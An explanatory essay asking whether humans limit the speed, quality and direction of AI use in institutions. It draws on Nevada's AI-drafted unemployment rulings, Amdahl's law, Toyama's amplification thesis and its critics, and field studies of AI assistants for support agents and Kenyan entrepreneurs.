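# Do people remain the limiting factor when AI is added to media and institutions?

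## What does it mean to say that people are the limiting factor?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now drafts, sorts and recommends in newsrooms, hospitals, courts and government offices, usually with a person somewhere in the process. Many writers on technology hold that these people limit what AI can do there. They argue that a tool multiplies the capacities and intentions its users already have but does not supply missing ones, a claim known as the amplification thesis. Others answer that a tool can remake an institution by changing costs, scale and who decides, and that the person who signs off often limits nothing. The two sides disagree partly because "limit" can refer to how soon AI has effects, how good its results are, or whose aims the results serve. People can be the limit on one of these without being the limit on the others.

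Unemployment appeals in Nevada show all three on a small scale. When someone appeals a decision on benefits, a state employee acting as referee hears the parties and then has 30 days to write a ruling. In March 2026 the state was about to move the writing to an AI tool run by Google. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool goes through the hearing material, checks it against state law and produces a ruling in about five minutes, which the referee must then approve. Review can add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The contract requires nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. An opinion column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as already in use.

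On speed, state senator Skip Daly doubted that Nevada would save much time if humans still had to check the work. On quality, Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much. On direction, the department's director, Christopher Sewell, insisted that the AI is only a tool and that officials keep the final say, meaning that the rulings still carry out the judgment of the state's own people.

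A limiting factor is the part of a process that would improve the outcome most if it were improved, while improving the other parts would change little. Daly has a reasonable argument about speed. If a ruling needs the full 30 minutes of review, making the software instantaneous would save 5 of the 35 minutes, while halving the review would save 15. A simple ruling that used to take 10 minutes now takes at least 15. But these times don't measure whether the rulings are right or whose judgment they express.

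One of these claims can be true when the others are false. Suppose the referee reads every draft for 20 minutes and then signs it regardless. The referee limits how fast rulings come out, but the rulings are only as accurate as the software's drafts, and those drafts determine the outcome in doubtful cases.

Now suppose the referee glances at each draft for ten seconds. People aren't holding up the queue, but they still limit the quality of the rulings. The draft can draw only on the hearing, so if the referee never asked why the claimant quit, a better model would write a better-worded ruling from the same incomplete record. Even so, people may not control the decisions, since the vendor's default settings may decide close cases.

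Suppose a department head configures an AI tool that decides claims to resolve every doubt against the claimant, and then abolishes review. The tool issues rulings at its own speed and makes mistakes about facts and law at its usual rate, and the rulings faithfully serve the head's purpose. In this case people limit only the system's direction, meaning the purpose it serves.

That last office also shows how ambiguous "people" is, because the department head there determines the course of every case while the referee limits nothing. If one person turns out not to be the limiting factor, a defender of the claim can always point to someone less directly involved, such as an engineer, manager or voter. The claim is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which person is the limiting factor.

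### In the loop, on the loop

The Nevada referee is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve or can change each AI output before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* monitors a process that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields in which the person has different jobs. In aviation, the operator is there to prevent harm. With autonomous weapons, someone must authorise the consequential act. In machine learning, people's corrections become training material. People who use the phrase may mean any of these jobs.

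*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a stricter test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no ruling goes out when the referee falls ill, the referee is a "gate" and is in the loop. If rulings go out unless someone stops them, that person is a "switch" and is on the loop. A reviewer who has an hour to veto each decision is therefore on the loop, although the looser everyday definition would put that reviewer in it. The difference matters for speed because only a gate necessarily holds up the queue. Baum and Laux also count someone who reads the logs once a week as on the loop, though that person's corrections reach only later decisions.

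A job title alone does not put a person on the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring together with intervening, so a supervisor may fail by missing a problem or by lacking the authority to halt the system after noticing one.

Both arrangements get harder with an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and connecting code that turn a model into an agent. A person can read the single answer a basic chatbot gives to a question, but an agent takes many intermediate actions, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that it often takes them faster than its user can meaningfully review them.

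So it helps to ask which decision a person is in the loop for. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. Its occupant must confirm lane changes (in the loop), may override the route (on the loop) and has no time to intervene in emergency braking, though somebody may have set its sensitivity beforehand. An AI agent handling a Nevada appeal might fetch the employer's records, pick the statute that seems to apply and draft the ruling. The referee who signs the ruling is in the loop for that decision, but possibly not for any of the choices that shaped it.

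### Amdahl's law

For speed there is a formula, and it comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for improving single processors over adding more of them, because some steps in a program must run one after another however many processors stand ready. Later engineers turned the argument into an equation:

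S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original working time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before. S is the speedup of the whole job, the old time divided by the new.

Suppose an office spends 100 hours on a batch of rulings, with 80 hours on work that AI can take over and 20 on work that stays with people. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the 80 hours shrink to 0.8, but people still need their 20. The batch then takes 20.8 hours, so the office works about 4.8 times as fast as before. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the 20 hours would remain, so no AI can make this office more than 5 times as fast. In general, if AI can take over a fraction p of the original hours, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p).

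In this example, the limiting factor is the part of the work where doubling the speed would save the most time. Doubling the AI's speed again, from 100 times to 200, raises the overall speedup from 4.8 times to 4.9, while halving the human hours instead raises it to about 9.3, so people are the limiting factor. If the office had a tool that only doubled the speed of its part, the batch would take 60 hours, 40 for the tool and 20 for the people. Doubling the tool's speed would then save 20 hours and halving the human work would save 10, so the tool would be the limiting factor. People can therefore become the limiting factor without getting slower, because the tool has become faster.

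When AI speeds up only a small part of a job, the whole job cannot get much faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If writing the design code takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole process goes only 1.235 times faster, and even instant code writing would raise that only to 1.25. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the whole debate about gains from AI depends on the share of work that stays human. If a quarter of the work must stay as it is, the overall gain is at most fourfold, and if a tenth must stay, it is at most tenfold.

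### When the human share moves

The law holds the human share fixed. In an office, that share is partly a rule somebody made, and somebody can change it.

Suppose the 20 human hours all go to reading drafts, and the office decides to read only one case in ten. Reading then takes 2 hours and the AI takes 0.8, so the batch takes 2.8 hours, nearly 36 times faster than at the start. The ceiling on the speedup rises from 5 to 50, although the AI has not changed. If half the human hours are hearings, which the office can't sample, the gain is far smaller. The batch then takes 10 hours of hearings, 1 of reading and 0.8 of AI, for a speedup of about 8.5.

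Sampling of this kind is an accepted practice, though it usually supplements other checks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for auditing decision logs in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Here sampling replaces full review, so nine rulings in ten now go out unread, including wrong ones, and for those cases the referee has moved from being in the loop to being on it. Offices review everything because nobody can tell which outputs are bad without the work of checking them, an assumption that *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds into its model of AI-assisted work.

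Budgets also affect how much of the work people do. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring of the networks. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

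People's share of the work can also grow. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes organisations where the person writing a report used to do about 80% of the work and an expert reviewer did the other 20%. Now that AI can write a 50-page draft in under half an hour, they estimate that the reviewer does more than 80%. Some reviewers cope by being less strict about what they approve.

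*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a team's workload to show that cases can wait longer even when human time per case falls. In a made-up example, an official receives a new case every 15 minutes on average, at random moments, and handles each by hand in exactly 10 minutes. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of 10 minutes before the official gets to a case. With AI drafts, nine cases in ten take 3 minutes, while the tenth contains an error that escapes review, comes back and takes an hour in all. Average work per case falls to 8.7 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 29 minutes because other cases have to wait while the official deals with the hour-long one.

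Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the human share of the work shrinks in the long run but doesn't vanish. People have to specify what they want, break the task up, check the output and fix mistakes, and in Liang's model each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent lowers the human minutes per unit of work, but a task twice as large still needs twice the minutes, until the agent needs no help at all. Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality. With automatic checks, such as software tests or formal proofs, the effort of verifying output need not grow with the amount of it. An agent that learned during the task would need fewer instructions over time, so the effort of specifying would grow more slowly than the task.

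Liang also gives John Gustafson's classic 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl, that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems and not just finish the old ones sooner. A referee with 20 minutes per case could have the AI search ten times as many documents in that time. Each case would take about as long as before, but the rulings might get better.

### What would count as evidence

Testing the claim that people limit speed requires measuring the total time from start to finish, because time saved on one task may not shorten the overall wait. The claim gains support if a faster model leaves the total almost unchanged while more reviewers or lighter review shorten it, and loses support if the total falls roughly in proportion to the model's speedup. It also fails where the wait has another cause. A clinical trial takes years no matter who runs it, and *Between Spark and Silicon*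 notes that in some workflows the draft was already finished before the scheduled review, so producing it faster doesn't shorten the wait.

We can test whether people limit quality by changing one side at a time, first giving the same people a better model, then giving the same model to better-trained people. People are the limit if the results depend more on their training than on the model. They are not if the model matters more, or if the model alone does as well as the pair. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can also add errors of their own. People would then limit quality in a sense that defenders of human judgment don't intend, because the results would improve without them.

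How often reviewers overrule the software is, by itself, weak evidence of whether they are checking its output. A referee who never changes a draft may be getting flawless drafts or may not be reading them. The EDPS checklist includes two better methods, planting known anomalies to see whether operators catch them and periodically testing how operators decide without the system.

Direction is the hardest to test, because many of the cases that matter have several defensible answers. One test would be to compare two organisations with opposed aims that use the same tool. The view that people set the direction gains support if each gets what it wanted, and loses support if both drift towards the tool's defaults. A person's signature on a decision is very weak evidence that a person directed it. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*,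 cites European guidelines under which a decision remains fully automated when a person routinely applies the machine's result without "any actual influence" on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes a similar view of an official who accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. In Nevada, the test would be to give the same close cases to different referees, then repeat them with a different model, and record which change alters who gets benefits.

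## Does technology only amplify what people already are?

According to the amplification thesis, two organisations with opposed aims that adopt the same tool will each get more of what they were already pursuing. The best-known version of the thesis comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who moved to Bangalore in 2004 to start a research group for Microsoft. His team used computers, phones and cameras to try to improve schools, farming, health care and small loans for India's poor. In HeraldK's newspaper column *How the human condition limits the power of technology*, Toyama recalls that the pilot projects generally went well, but the same gadgets then did nothing, or did harm, in the hands of "indifferent administrators and dysfunctional organizations". After about fifty projects, he named the pattern the Law of Amplification.

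Toyama's book *Geek Heresy* (2015) compares technology to a lever that "amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions". Newport quotes this definition in *Technology Alone Won't Make You Better at What You Do* and applies it to office email. Toyama makes the point more exactly in an academic paper, *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011). He argues that technology's effect is "multiplicative, and not additive", and concludes that no tool can replace intent or capacity that people lack.

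The most successful project to come out of the Indian work was Digital Green, which films local farmers demonstrating better techniques and shows the videos to their neighbours. It works only where some organisation already trains farmers. Toyama wrote in 2010 that the "limiting factor" in spreading it was the number of groups doing that training well, and that more camcorders would not help (quoted in the World Bank's *Technophiles, beware*).

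Toyama looked back over fifty projects to work out what separated the successes from the failures. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that good, committed organisations succeeded and that dysfunctional ones failed however good the technology was. Fifty projects are a lot of experience, but it is easy to see dysfunction in the people who ran a project once you know it failed.

### Access, capacity and motivation

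Toyama's 2011 paper gives three reasons why the same technology does more for people who are already well off. They have better access to it, can do more with it, and more often want to use it in ways that improve their position.

His main case is the telecentre, a room of internet-connected computers that a government, charity or company sets up in a poor village. Telecentres are meant to equalise access, but often they don't manage even that. Many charge fees. In Indian villages, organisers tend to put them in the busy upper-caste quarter for practical reasons, which keeps lower-caste villagers away. The software is a barrier too, since companies write it for customers with money. Africa has over 2,000 languages, but almost all the software used there is in European languages.

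Toyama isolates the effect of people's capacity by imagining that a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village are given identical computers and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, contacts and confidence. Since the computers are the same, the difference must come from the people.

As for motivation, surveys of villages with a computer found that its main users were young men, who played games and watched films and pornography. Toyama doesn't blame them, because well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings on self-improvement either, and a farmer whose harvest depends on pests and weather may have learned that effort rarely brings results.

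Most telecentres could not cover their running costs, over $100 a month in a typical rural area, and many closed. The few that did well had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Toyama calls the presence of such a person "the single best predictor of success". Free computers in public libraries in the United States do seem to help people on low incomes, and he attributes the difference to better schooling and stronger institutions.

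### A product and a sum

As a formula, Toyama's claim is:

effect = tool × capacity × intent

In an example with two schools, capacity is the points of learning that staff and pupils could produce in a year if everyone tried. Intent measures how far people use that capacity for or against learning, from −1 (fully against) to 1 (fully for). The tool has a value of 1 with the existing equipment and 1.5 with laptops that make everyone 50% more effective.

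The strong school has a capacity of 10 and an intent of 0.8, so it scores 8 points without laptops and 12 with them. The weak school has a capacity of 4 and an intent of 0.5, so it goes from 2 points to 3. Both scores rise by half, but the gap widens from 6 points to 9. If the weak school's intent were −0.5, say because the head mainly used the equipment to fake attendance records, its score would fall from −2 to −3 with laptops.

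Now suppose that the tool adds a fixed benefit wherever it goes:

effect = (capacity × intent) + benefit

If technology adds 3 points, the strong school goes from 8 to 11 and the weak one from 2 to 5. The gap stays at 6, and the weak school more than doubles its result. A school where nobody teaches or tries to learn also gains 3 points, whereas it would gain nothing if technology multiplied what people do.

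Multiplying the factors does not by itself make people the limiting factor, because raising any one factor by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. In the weak school, training that lifted intent from 0.5 to 0.75 would add the same 3 points as the laptops. Toyama's advice also depends on the premise that in the poorest places capacity and intent are close to zero, while equipment is easy to buy. He recognises this in *Kentaro Toyama Responds*, his answer to critics, where he recommends investing first in whichever factor "is most lacking" and says that for the poorest countries this is human capital.

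The simple product also can't explain why computers would harm a school. If a school's result is above zero, multiplying it by 1.5 can only improve it. But Toyama says that computers make weak schools worse, and Bergstein (2017), in *Putting Technology in Its Place*, reports that computers did damage in some of the Indian schools.

A passage from Toyama's *Geek Heresy*, quoted by Seliger (2015), suggests a fix. Children naturally want both to learn and to distract themselves, and a computer amplifies both desires. The weak school's 2 points could then be 5 points of learning minus 3 of distraction, and the strong school's 8 could be 9 minus 1. If laptops multiply learning by 1.2 and distraction by 2, the weak school falls from 2 to 0 (6 minus 6) and the strong one rises from 8 to 8.8 (10.8 minus 2). This matches Toyama's claim that the same laptop helps good schools and hurts bad ones.

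But this repair makes the result depend on the two multipliers, which are properties of the laptop. If the laptop had no games and left distraction unchanged, the weak school would rise from 2 to 3. Whoever designs the laptop therefore helps decide which of the children's desires has the greater effect.

### Agre on politics

Philip Agre, an information scientist whose work Toyama builds on, had already allowed for technology to amplify unequally. Agre's *Real-Time Politics* (2002) argues against technological determinism, the view that a technology's properties drive social change largely regardless of what its users intend. Writers at the time variously predicted that the internet would decentralise power, centralise it, or replace parliaments with referendums. Agre answered that the internet "changes nothing on its own" but can amplify existing forces, which might then change something.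 By forces, he meant the combined effect of what institutions organise people to do.

In election campaigns, for example, cheaper opinion research lets both parties aim more precisely at voters in the middle, which pushes elections towards near-ties. It also helps a party that controls how electoral districts are drawn to pack them with reliable voters, which makes contests lopsided. Agre thought the second effect far outweighed the first in elections to the US Congress. Nobody could have predicted this from the polling software alone, without knowing who draws the districts.

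Agre also thought that the forces inside an institution are often in balance, and that amplifying some of them more than others can upset that balance. He distinguished this view from a more pessimistic one, which predicts that technology will leave the structure of power unchanged. The pessimistic view builds on findings like those of James Danziger and colleagues, whose 1982 study of American local governments found that the groups already in power shaped the computer systems, which then helped to keep them in power.

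### Laptops in Peru

Toyama's most prominent opponent was Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, a project to give children in poor countries cheap, rugged laptops. MIT News reports that at a debate in December 2010, Toyama said computers help pupils in good schools and tend to hurt schools that function badly. Negroponte called various remarks by the other panellists "wrong", "ridiculous" and "nonsense".

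The One Laptop per Child programme in Peru allowed a randomised comparison of rural primary schools. An early evaluation, summarised in VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*, found no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months, though the benefits might have needed more time. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools through ten years of official records. Schools with laptops did no better academically, and there was some evidence that their pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. The pupils were no more likely to finish school or enrol at university. They became better with computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve.

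The 2024 version of *Laptops in the Long-Run* reported that the laptops significantly reduced the share of pupils who completed primary and secondary school. The 2025 version finds no significant effect on completion, so Peru is weak evidence that computers harm struggling schools.

The results count against the additive model, because if laptops added a large fixed benefit everywhere, it should have shown up across 531 schools over ten years. The results fit the multiplicative model, in which one factor may have been near zero because teachers received some training, but their own digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the technology in class. But the average effect would also be zero if these laptops didn't help anyone learn mathematics. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show that schools with strong teaching gained while the others did not.

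Toyama cites randomised trials by the economist Leigh Linden in India and Colombia. Pupils did better when computers supplemented a teacher's lessons and worse when computers replaced the teacher. A large programme had little effect, apparently because teachers did not incorporate the computers into their lessons. Similar equipment had opposite effects depending on what the teacher was doing, which a fixed benefit from computers can't explain.

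### Phones and fish in Kerala

The best-known counterevidence comes from fishing villages in the south Indian state of Kerala, where Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed beach markets before and after mobile phones arrived. Before phones, fishermen at sea could not learn prices along the coast and had time to visit only one market a day, so nearly all of them sold in their home market. Just before closing on 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers left and had to dump their sardines, while 27 buyers within fifteen kilometres were about to go home without fish.

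Phone companies then put up towers in one region after another, which gave Jensen a natural experiment. Before the first region had phones, prices in 54% of its pairs of markets differed by more than the cost of sailing between them. After phones arrived, the figure fell to 3%, while it hardly changed in the two regions still without them. It fell in those regions too as each got phones. Waste, which had been 5 to 8% of the daily catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% on average, and consumers paid about 4% less.

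Fishermen gained from phones without anyone first reforming the industry or teaching them to want more money. Boats with phones gained about 184 rupees a day, and boats without them gained about 97, because phone owners now took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large. Multiplying technology by what people already are can't explain the second gain if we apply it boat by boat, since a boat without a phone should have gained nothing.

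Toyama (2010), in *Can Technology End Poverty?*, calls the research rigorous but objects to the one-sided view of phones that development agencies took from it. He says people everywhere want to talk and are good at it, so phones had plenty to amplify. Some of what they amplified was wasteful, and he gives the example of a rickshaw puller on a dollar a day who pays to change his ring tone.

With this answer he can keep the thesis, but not the claim that people are always the limiting factor. Kerala's fishermen were skilled and wanted a better price. They lacked information, and phones supplied it. Archon Fung, a political scientist who replied to Toyama in Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, describes technology as one piece of a puzzle. Phones help farmers when market information is the missing piece and the water, soil and roads are already in place.

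In Kerala, people had spent decades building the credit and sales arrangements that fishers used alongside phones. Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, conducted 80 interviews there in 2012. They found no reason to reject Jensen's result about prices, but they found much that his model leaves out. Moneylenders used to advance cash to boat owners and then take the catch at whatever price they chose. From the 1980s, cooperatives weakened the moneylenders' control by offering loans and hiring auctioneers to sell on the fishers' behalf. Owners of the largest boats borrowed from investors at several landing sites, so they had an auctioneer to phone at each one. Owners of smaller boats mostly kept selling at home. One of them had sold elsewhere five or six times in the past year, and only because he had been fishing near another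 market.

The market needed both the cooperatives and the phones. A phone is much less useful to a fisher who must sell to his creditor. But the cooperatives were there before the phones, and in January 1997 fishermen were still throwing away sardines a short sail from willing buyers.

### Presses, railways and bridges

Toyama argues against enthusiasts who expect a gadget to fix a school. Historians and philosophers of technology have made stronger cases that tools have power of their own.

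Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), argued that print changed what scholars could achieve with the abilities they already had. A scribe who copied an astronomical table added new mistakes to the old ones, so scholars spent much of their effort slowing the decay of their texts. A printer issued hundreds of matching copies. Readers in different cities could find the same error on the same page and write in, and the next edition could correct it. Knowledge began to accumulate, although the early printers were mostly trying to sell books. Eisenstein called printing one agent of change among several.

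Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were full of piracy and error, and that readers could trust them only after printers and booksellers had spent generations building conventions that made them reliable. His objection is much like Srinivasan and Burrell's about Kerala. It implies that the press depended on institutions, but it doesn't show that scribes with equally good institutions could have achieved what the press did.

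In *Understanding Media* (1964), Marshall McLuhan attacked a view very close to the amplification thesis. David Sarnoff, head of the broadcasting company RCA, had said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. McLuhan compared this view to sleepwalking. He argued that a medium matters because of the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings into people's lives, whatever they use it to carry. Railways, for example, sped up and enlarged existing travel, which produced new kinds of cities, work and leisure regardless of the freight they carried.

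It is hard to say what evidence would prove McLuhan wrong, but he exposes a gap in Toyama's case. Toyama judges television a disappointment because it did little for schooling or farming and because viewers, given the choice, preferred entertainment. He is measuring television against its promoters' hopes. McLuhan was talking about what happened to evenings, conversation and politics once every household had a set, and Toyama doesn't count those effects.

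Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is famous for the story that Robert Moses, the planner who built much of modern New York, supposedly kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from Long Island's beaches by making the parkway bridges too low for buses. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the rules barred buses from the parkways anyway. Even if the story were true, it would fit Toyama's view, since Moses would have used the bridges to do what he already intended.

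Winner's tomato harvester is a better example. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and thousands of farmworkers lost their jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. An amplification theorist can say that the harvester magnified the advantage large growers already had over small ones, but it did so because of its price and size, and a small, cheap harvester would have magnified something else. Winner also argued that some technologies leave little choice. A state that owns nuclear weapons needs a strict chain of command to control them, whatever its citizens think about hierarchy.

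Sociologists who study the social construction of technology argue that a tool does not start with a fixed character. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in 1984, using the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. The air-filled tyre began as a remedy for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until it won races. People agreed on what "the bicycle" meant only after such disputes died down.

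This is a problem for determinists, because the properties they say drive society are themselves the outcome of a social contest. It is also awkward for Toyama, whose formula takes the tool as given. Winner complained in 1993 that these sociologists study the groups that argue over a design and neglect the people who have no say in it but have to live with the results.

### Can any result count against the thesis?

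According to *Geek Heresy*, as quoted in Foresight International's *Contesting Silicon Valley's Default View(s) of the Future*, a single law explains why the internet helps free speech in America, helps to silence critics in China and spreads falsehoods in Russia. But if the internet had weakened Chinese censorship, the same law could have explained that too, as the amplification of a wish for free speech. The law can't be proved wrong if its supporters can wait until they see the result to decide what people's capacity and intent were.

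Researchers can test the amplification claim by measuring capacity and intent before the technology arrives. In a school laptop program, they can record how often teachers turn up, how well they teach and what pupils do with their free time. If laptops multiply capacity and intent, the strongest schools should gain the most points. If weak schools gain as much or more, the prediction has failed.

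The economist Jenny Aker, also writing in Boston Review, described a literacy project in Niger that used mobile phones. Women there had much less education than men but learned faster with the phones. Aker's explanation is that men could travel and had other chances to practise reading, while women were more confined and had few. The phone made up for an opportunity they lacked, which Toyama says technology can't do. Some trials of AI at work have also found that weaker performers gain the most, while others have found that stronger performers do.

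Toyama replied that the phones supplemented an intensive eight-month course run by a charity, Catholic Relief Services, and that the phones alone would have taught nobody to read. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why the less educated group learned faster. He could say that the women were more motivated, but unless somebody had measured their motivation beforehand, that explanation would make the thesis unfalsifiable.

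Aker also argued that the size of a gain depends on whether we measure it in dollars or as a share of income. If a mobile money service brings a professional $500 a month and a farmer $10, the professional gains more dollars, but the $500 is a quarter of the professional's income and the $10 is 80% of the farmer's. The same service can therefore widen the gap in dollars, as Toyama worries, and still bring the poorer person the larger relative benefit, as Aker argues. Anyone testing the thesis has to choose the measure in advance.

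### Do tools change what people want?

The formula assumes that people have an intent before they use a tool, but Fung doubts that they always do. He argues that users may not know what a technology is good for until they try it, and the people who set up India's telecentres did not expect customers to come mainly for games and pornography. In the comments under The Jester (2010), in *Boston Review*, a reader of Toyama's blog similarly objected that technology also creates new possibilities.

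Toyama answers that the desires were already there in latent form. He uses guns as his example. Supporters of gun rights say that people do the killing, and opponents say that guns make killing easier. Toyama thinks amplification reconciles the two views, because guns magnify a "latent hurtful intent" that would otherwise stay muted or do less damage. Similarly, he says that M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, amplified an existing custom of sending money home to the countryside. He calls it "wishful thinking" to expect an extension of the technology to create an intent that isn't there.

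The M-PESA case is convincing because we know people were sending money home before the service existed. The argument is circular when the only evidence of a latent desire is what people did once they had the tool. People also have many latent desires, most of which they never act on. If a gun in the drawer turns a quarrel into a killing, the anger may well have been there already, but so were second thoughts, and the gun made the anger easier to act on.

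Television is a harder case for Toyama's theory. His own paper cites evidence that cable television empowered rural women in India, and studies suggesting that programmes full of urban values change rural attitudes. One charity makes soap operas for that purpose, so in that case the technology amplifies the charity's intent. But Toyama says commercial channels just give viewers the entertainment they want. If watching them leaves a woman wanting more say in her household, television has changed her motivation, which it was supposed only to multiply. Toyama also says that upbringing and environment shape motivation, and television becomes part of that environment after enough years.

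### When more becomes different

Suppose a welfare office makes 5,000 decisions a week by hand. One in a hundred people appeals, so the tribunal gets 50 appeals a week and has time to hear 100. The office then buys software that makes ten times as many decisions with the same aims and the same error rate. The tribunal now gets 500 appeals a week, and its backlog grows by 400 a week. After a year, more than 20,000 people are waiting. They all still have a right to appeal, but the delay makes it of little use to most of them.

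The software only multiplied what the office was already doing, so in one sense the thesis holds. But the office has become a different kind of institution for the people who depend on it, and this could happen without anyone intending it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the pursuit of supposed welfare debts, made a similar jump in scale.

Agre anticipated this when he wrote that some of the changes brought by the internet would be more of the same, but that others would be "qualitative, as the existing accommodations become untenable", and that institutions might break up or lose their functions to rivals. The Nautilus Institute's *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World* likewise predicts that new kinds of institution will appear after selective amplification has upset the balance of forces behind the old ones. In the welfare office, the balance was between the speed of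 officials and the speed of judges, and it lasted only because both worked by hand. The office could restore it by slowing the software down or paying for more judges, but only if someone with the authority to do so is watching the queue.

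## Does AI help strong performers more than weak ones?

If AI multiplies what people can already do, the best workers should gain the most, and the gaps between people and between organisations should widen. Two field studies that measured how well people were doing before they got the tool had opposite results.

### Support agents with a chat assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. Most work in the Philippines, and their customers are small businesses in the United States. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of these agents an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

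Agents in the same team got the assistant at different times because the AI supplier had only two trainers and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have the assistant. The company did not choose the agents at random, so this comparison would mislead if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. That is less of a concern because 22 agents whom the company had picked at random, from about 50 in an earlier pilot, improved by a similar amount.

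With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, about 2.3 instead of 2. The researchers ranked agents beforehand on their speed, the share of problems they solved and how satisfied their customers were. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant, while the top fifth resolved no more than before and saw their success rate and customer satisfaction fall slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

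This is the opposite of what the amplification thesis predicts, whether gains are measured in problems or percentages. Output rose in all three skill groups, including the top one, which counts against the explanation that agents who ranked low after a bad stretch recovered by themselves while lucky ones slipped back.

The assistant seems to have given weak agents a skill they lacked, which technology can't do under Toyama's law. But the skill came from other people. The supplier had trained the assistant on past chats, labelled by how they turned out and by whether one of the company's best agents had handled them. Weak agents with the assistant began to write more like strong ones, and they kept some of their gains even when the software was down. So the assistant spread a skill that was new to the weak agents but that the company already had. A defender of the thesis can reconcile it with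 this result only by giving up the claim about individuals.

The company's best agents followed more of the AI assistant's suggestions over time, although doing so slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Future versions of the assistant will learn from those chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that these versions will be worse at solving new problems if top agents contribute fewer ideas of their own.

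### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half could ask questions over WhatsApp and get answers from an assistant built on GPT-4, typically three to five suggestions at a time. The other half got standard business guides, which almost nobody mentioned using.

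On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit, but the results differed between businesses that started above and below the median, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%. The loss is more certain than the gain. In the 2024 version, the improvement among strong businesses was only borderline statistically significant, while chance is an unlikely explanation for the decline among weak ones or for the difference between the two groups.

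Simple multiplication can't explain the harm, just as it can't with computers in weak schools. To find the cause, Otis and colleagues compared the owners' questions, the assistant's answers and what the owners then did.

Strong and weak owners asked similar numbers of questions about similar subjects. They also got similar advice, about 24 suggestions each on average. A model trained to guess whether a business was strong or weak did no better than chance, whether it used the owner's questions or the assistant's answers.

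Weak and strong owners acted on different advice. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weak owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weak owners with the assistant. A price cut lowers revenue if it brings in no new customers. Strong owners with the assistant described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

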